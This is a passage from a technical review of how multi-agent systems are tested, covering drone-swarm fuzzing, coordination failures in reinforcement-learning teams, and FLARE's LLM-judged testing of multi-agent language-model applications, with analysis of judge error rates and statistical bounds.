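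*Correct-by-Design Control Synthesis of Stochastic Multi-agent Systems* (2025) avoids joint states by building a separate model of each agent from its equation of motion. In an example with 20 agents, each model has 100 cells, so the models have 2,000 cells in total, compared with $10^{40}$ combinations of cells in a joint model. Each agent can be analysed separately because the requirement is that every agent stays within its own limits. The guarantee still weakens as the group grows. If the agents are independent and each stays within its limits 99% of the time, all 20 do so about 82% of the time.

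A black-box tester cannot prove with finitely many tests that two agents are identical or that they do not affect each other. Even agents with the same software can differ in their sensors, their network delays or what they have learned.

### Testing small groups

A tester can also run small groups and assume that larger ones behave the same way. If every possible failure among three controlled cars involves only two of them, testing the three pairs is enough. At the earlier resolution, that takes about 6.5 billion tests instead of 100 trillion. The advantage is less clear for a random search, because a single ten-car run tests 45 pairs. With identical cars, testing one pair at a time is faster only if a two-car run takes less than 1/45 as long as a ten-car run.

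The assumption can fail without warning. Suppose the cars coordinate their braking over a radio channel that carries at most eight messages at a time. With up to eight cars, every message arrives, and a tester might prove that all groups of this size are safe. With nine cars, a message is lost every time they all brake. Because this failure isn't rare, a few nine-car tests would probably expose it, but it would never appear in tests with eight or fewer cars.

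Testers get some warning of other failures. In the line of cars that each exaggerate changes in the gap by 20%, suppose every gap starts with a margin of 3 m above the limit, and the lead car's hardest braking reduces the first gap by 1 m. The smallest margin is then 2 m with one follower, 1.3 m with four and about 1 cm with seven. With eight followers, the last gap falls below the limit by about 0.6 m. Every group of up to seven followers passes, but a tester who records the robustness for each group size can see the margin shrinking and predict the failure.

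For some simple protocols, mathematicians have proved that if small groups behave correctly, groups of any size do. Those proofs use the protocol's rules, which a black-box tester does not have. A tester who relies on small groups should therefore also run some tests with the full number of agents the system will have in use. If 300 independent full-size runs all pass, they bound the failure probability at about 1% under the tested distribution, no matter how many agents it takes to cause a failure.

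## What tests of many-agent systems have found

Researchers have searched for failures in drone swarms, small teams trained by reinforcement learning, and groups of language models that share a task, and all of these searches found some. The evidence varies widely in how well it shows that the failures were real and that a guided search was needed to find them.

### Drone swarms

Wei, Timmis and Alexander (2017) pointed out in *Evolving Test Environments to Identify Faults in Swarm Robotics Algorithms* that little evidence supports the common assumption that robot swarms are dependable. They used evolutionary search to design test environments that expose faults.

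*SWARMFLAWFINDER* (Jung, Ahad and colleagues, 2022) tested four published swarm programs by adding attack drones to simulated missions. The programs controlled 4, 8, 10 and 15 drones respectively, and their tasks were navigation, searching and rescue. The search chose each attack drone's position and one of four strategies, such as chasing a swarm member. A mission failed if it took about twice its usual time, or if a swarm member hit an object or another member. Collisions with an attack drone did not count.

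The search used influence instead of robustness to choose attacks. For each test, it simulated slightly altered versions of the mission to estimate how much each drone and obstacle had affected every drone's movements. It then favoured attacks that produced new patterns of influence. This can help where robustness barely changes from one attack to another, but the search gives harmless new patterns as much weight as dangerous ones.

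The search tested each program for 24 hours and found 42 flaws in total, all of which the programs' developers acknowledged. Some could not have shown up in a test of a single drone. In one program, for example, the pull towards the swarm grew as a drone fell further behind, until it outweighed the instruction to avoid walls and the drone flew into one. Another program assigned tasks by bidding but did not exclude crashed drones, so it could assign a task to a crashed drone and wait forever.

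Jung and colleagues also wrote fixes, applied them one at a time, and searched each repaired program for another 24 hours. The flaw that each fix targeted did not reappear. This is stronger evidence than finding nothing usually provides, because the same search had found the flaw within 24 hours before the repair. It is not proof, since a fix can make a failure rarer without removing it. When the researchers applied all the fixes to the navigation program together, two flaws remained because their fixes conflicted, and two settings had to be retuned by hand.

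Estimating influence takes many simulations. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RSFuzz*, calculate that one test with 15 drones and 1,400 time steps needs 19 extra simulations per step, one for each drone and one for each of four features of the surroundings, or 26,600 in all. They describe the cost as growing exponentially with the size of the swarm and the length of the mission, but by their own figures it grows more slowly. With 30 drones, the same test would need 34 extra simulations per step, or 47,600 in all, though each would take longer.

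Their own tool, RSFuzz, goes back to using robustness to guide the search. It targets the drone with the strongest links to its neighbours, considers several nearby positions for an attack drone, and starts from the one that lowers robustness most. Even the version with several attackers activates only one in each iteration, so it does not look for failures that need two attacks at once.

RSFuzz calculates robustness from five requirements: each drone must avoid obstacles, limit its speed, limit its acceleration, stay neither too close to nor too far from its neighbours, and keep approaching the goal. It scales and adds the five values for each drone, then averages the totals over the swarm. Averaging can hide the danger to a single drone.

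Three of the five published formulas also differ from the usual definition of robustness. The formula for spacing takes the larger of two margins, but the usual definition takes the smaller when two conditions are joined by "and". If drones must stay between 1 and 5 m apart, touching drones score +5 and drones a safe 3 m apart score +2. A search for low scores would therefore steer drones away from a collision. The formulas for acceleration and for progress towards the goal have the wrong sign. These differences may be printing errors, since Zhou and colleagues say they follow the definitions in an existing software library, but anyone reusing the method should check the code.

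RSFuzz beat the previous best method on three swarm programs by an average of 17.75% in effectiveness and 38.4% in efficiency. Zhou and colleagues also confirmed some of the failures with small real drones.

Other researchers tamper with a drone's data instead of adding an attacker. Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2023) showed that sending false GPS signals to one drone can make other drones veer off course, and *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* describes two more tools that search for such attacks. *Automated Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Multi-Robot Navigation Systems* reports that a single piece of false data can make robots collide. As in the chasing-cars benchmark, the disturbance enters through one vehicle and spreads, so the search has to control only one source of disturbance.

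A swarm can also fail without an attacker, and a coarse simulator can hide the failure. *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* describes a drone formation controlled by belief-desire-intention agents, programs that keep explicit records of their beliefs, goals and current plans. A leader flew in a circle while the followers tried to stay evenly spaced around it. The researchers ran each setting with 100 random seeds, without guided search, and measured how far the followers were from their ideal positions.

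Each drone repeatedly senses, decides and acts. When the simulator ran this whole cycle for every drone in step, once per second, the followers held the formation. When it simulated the three stages separately, with delays between them, the followers lost the formation at one cycle per second but held it at two. As the drones' timing drifted further apart, the simulation's level of detail affected the results even at two cycles per second. When the same program ran on an ordinary computer, with the drones running independently, the formation errors again failed to settle.

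The researchers deliberately wrote a program that depends on tight timing, so the result demonstrates a failure rather than uncovering an unexpected one. But a search confined to the coarse simulation could run forever without finding this failure.

### Teams trained to cooperate

Most existing tests of learned teams disturb what the agents observe or do. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, look for situations in which agents fail to cooperate without any interference. They define a coordination failure as one caused by agents choosing incompatible actions, rather than by one agent's inability to act well on its own. For example, two robots might enter the same doorway from opposite sides and collide, although each made a sensible choice by its own estimates. A robot hitting the frame of an empty doorway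 would not count, because the cause is its own poor driving.

They acknowledge that their experiments cannot separate the two cases. They count a run as a failure if the team's total reward is as low as in the worst 5% of random tests of the same team. A low reward shows that a run went badly, but not why. In a two-agent game, agents that shared one neural network collided in 22% of failing runs and 16% of other runs. Agents with separate networks collided in 48% of failing runs and 22% of other runs. Collisions were more common in failing runs, but most failing runs had none.

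This definition also ensures there are failures to find, because even an excellent team has a worst 5% of runs. The failure counts therefore measure how well a search finds a team's bad runs, not whether the team is safe.

Gross and colleagues used four simple games. In Simple Spread, two to six agents must cover a set of landmarks without colliding; the other three games had two agents each. They used a genetic search to look for the agents' starting positions that gave the lowest total reward. They allowed each method up to 1,000 runs and repeated each experiment 25 times.

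The researchers also tested a filter called DisQ. Each agent's network estimates how much reward the team can still earn, and because the agents share the reward, their estimates should roughly agree. DisQ adds up the differences between every pair of estimates and skips any starting state where the total is below a threshold. They set the threshold so that about one in ten random starting states would pass. DisQ needs the agents' internal estimates, so it is not a black-box method.

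The table shows the percentage of executed Simple Spread runs that failed. For random testing it is 5% by definition.

| Agents | Shared network, genetic | Shared network, genetic with DisQ | Separate networks, genetic | Separate networks, genetic with DisQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.7 | 7.6 | 15.0 | 20.3 |
| 3 | 20.7 | 5.9 | 13.0 | 11.7 |
| 4 | 27.2 | 26.4 | 10.8 | 15.0 |
| 5 | 19.2 | 22.0 | 16.3 | 14.3 |
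| 6 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 6.7 |

With up to five agents, plain genetic search produced failures 1.7 to 5.4 times as often as random testing, but with six it did no better. The size of the search space does not obviously explain such a sudden drop, since a sixth agent adds only two coordinates to the existing ten. The six-agent teams were also trained separately, so the cause is unclear.

The genetic search was limited in two ways. Its population was 200, so 1,000 runs allowed only five generations, the first of them random. The search also controlled only the agents' starting positions, while the rest of the scene changed at random in every run. In two-agent Simple Spread, the starting positions accounted for 7% of the variation in reward. A low reward was therefore mostly due to chance differences in the rest of the scene, and generating new starting positions from the low-scoring ones helped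 little. In a game about fighting zombies, the starting positions accounted for 0.4%, and no method did noticeably better than random. Gross and colleagues say that a genetic search that controlled the whole starting scene could do better.

DisQ's main benefit is finding failures in fewer runs. In a game where one agent tells another where to go, genetic search with DisQ found 1,008 failures in 4,444 runs when the agents had separate networks, while random testing found 1,250 in 25,000. But in random tests of two-agent Simple Spread, DisQ would have skipped the starts that led to 84% of the failures with a shared network and 78% of those with separate networks. Once the filter's threshold is set, a search that uses it will never run the skipped starts, however long it continues. An asymptotically complete search therefore loses that guarantee when it uses DisQ, unless the tester also runs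 a fixed share of the skipped starts.

### Groups of language models

*FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests applications in which several language models divide up a job, such as making a short video. It covers 16 open-source applications of 80 to 550 lines of code, all built with the AutoGen framework. Such applications rarely come with a specification that a computer can check, so FLARE uses a language model to write one from the source code.

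The specification covers the order in which the agents should act, when the job should end, what each agent should produce, and how it should use its software tools. In the video application, the director must wait for the voice actor and graphic designer to finish before creating the video, and must then end the job. Three of the researchers checked the 64 parts of the specifications by hand and found 61 correct. But a specification derived from a program can't reveal that the program's instructions were wrong.

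FLARE starts with a set of task descriptions and varies how the agents run. It can give one agent a different language model, change how random that agent's output is, or, in some applications, rearrange the agents' starting order. It keeps the wording of each task fixed because a new task would need a new specification. Replacing an agent's language model changes the system under test, so a failure found this way may not occur with the model the developer chose.

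The search favours changes that increase either of two coverage measures. Inter-agent coverage is the share of permitted speaking orders that occurred in at least one test. Intra-agent coverage is the share of listed behaviours that occurred. The list contains each agent's tasks and three kinds of misbehaviour: empty replies, unproductive loops and straying from the assigned role. A language model matches each run to items on the list.

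FLARE reached 96.9% inter-agent coverage, compared with 87.4% for the best of three existing testing tools. Its intra-agent coverage was about 91%, compared with 90.1%. Hui and colleagues call the second difference insignificant and suggest that the agents' tasks were simple enough for ordinary runs to cover.

Tests can cover most speaking orders but little of the agents' behaviour. The video application, as configured, permits only one order: script writer, voice actor, graphic designer, director. A single completed run therefore gives 100% inter-agent coverage, whatever the agents wrote. In another application, an agent told to analyse property in Rome analysed Milan instead, which need not affect the speaking order. Even if each of four messages could only be right or wrong, one speaking order would include 16 combinations. The coverage measure also leaves out forbidden orders, although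 speaking out of turn is one of the failures that FLARE looks for.

Intra-agent coverage includes misbehaviour in its list of items to cover, so a well-behaved application cannot reach 100%. Without those items, FLARE and the strongest rival tool on this measure both scored 100%, so the measure no longer distinguished them.

To decide whether a run passed, one language model compares a shortened log with the specification and reports any violations. A second model reviews the reports, and the two exchange messages until they agree or reach a round limit. The log keeps only excerpts from the beginning, middle and end of each agent's messages, so both models can miss an error elsewhere in a long message.

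FLARE reported 56 failures and five crashes. In 25 of the failures, an agent did its task wrongly. Another 16 involved software tools, 11 involved jobs that ended too early or too late, and four involved agents speaking out of turn. The existing testing tools found between two and six crashes each and none of the other failures, because they can recognise only crashes. FLARE's judges might have found many of the same failures in the runs those tools produced. The comparison therefore shows the value of a judge that understands the task, but gives little evidence about whether FLARE's search is better.

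### What a fallible judge changes

A counterexample is normally conclusive because anyone can replay the input and recalculate the robustness. But if a language model labels which runs failed, a label can be wrong even when the run was recorded accurately.

Suppose 5% of runs fail, and a judge flags 90% of those but also 5% of the good runs. In 1,000 runs, it flags 45 real failures and about 48 good runs, so more than half of its reports are false. If a second judge with the same error rates reviewed the flagged runs, these numbers would fall to about 41 and two, provided its mistakes were independent of the first judge's. If it made the same mistakes, neither number would change. FLARE's two judges read the same log and specification and follow the same reasoning steps, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent.

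False alarms also undermine the guarantees for unlimited search. A judge that wrongly flags one good run in a thousand has a 95% chance of reporting at least one failure in 3,000 runs of a system that never fails. An unlimited search will eventually report a failure whether or not one exists.

Missed failures weaken statistical bounds on the failure rate. If a judge recognises only half of all failures, 3,000 independent runs with no reported failure give an upper bound of 0.2% instead of 0.1%. If nobody knows how many failures the judge misses, there is no valid bound.

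Hui and colleagues describe a human check of the specifications, but they don't report a similar check of the 56 failures. When they ran FLARE with Gemini 3 Pro instead of GPT-4.1, the number of reported failures rose from 56 to 67, while inter-agent coverage fell from 96.9% to 90.6% and intra-agent coverage from 91.4% to 81.6%. They attribute the extra failures to Gemini's better reasoning. Gemini may also have raised more false alarms, but finding out would require examining the reports.

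A short program can confirm some of the reports, such as that an agent spoke out of turn or that a conversation reached its maximum length. But the largest group, 15 cases in which an agent departed from its instructions, needs a person's judgement. Ordinary test programs also make mistakes, as Chambers and colleagues found in their drone tests, so a reported failure is best treated as a lead until someone has confirmed it.

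### How far the results go

The experiments on learned teams compare guided search with random testing most directly, and the benefit of guidance ranged from large to none. Zhou and colleagues' main figures compare one guided search with another, so they do not show whether either is better than random attacks. Two of the three methods tested against FLARE randomly change the raw characters of the input, which often produces text that the application can't process. A fairer baseline would run each application repeatedly on ordinary tasks and give the logs to the same judges. Random seeds alone exposed the failure in the belief-desire-intention drones once the simulation was detailed enough.

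The drone studies offer the best evidence that failures are real, because developers acknowledged them or researchers reproduced them outside the original simulation. Gross and colleagues' 25 repetitions show that the failure rates are fairly stable, but not that a run from particular starting positions would fail again. Their genetic search records the agents' starting positions and randomizes the rest of the scene, so a repeated run can give a different result. Language models can also respond differently to the same task, and Hui and colleagues do not report how often a failing test failed again.

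There is little evidence about larger groups. Gross and colleagues varied the number of agents within one game, but only up to six. Jung and colleagues used a different swarm size for each program, so the effect of size cannot be separated from that of the program. Zhou and colleagues' averages do not show whether RSFuzz's advantage depends on swarm size. Hui and colleagues did not change the team in each application, and the formation study varied timing but not the number of drones.

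These studies present their results only as empirical testing. However, Gross and colleagues also ran 25,000 random tests of each team, which could support a statistical bound. In the game where agents collect coins, at most 0.04% of those runs, or about ten, had a reward more than two standard deviations below the team's average. With 95% confidence, the probability of such a run is therefore below about 0.07% when starts are drawn at random in the same way. The bound applies only to unusually low rewards, not to collisions or other violations of a fixed safety requirement.
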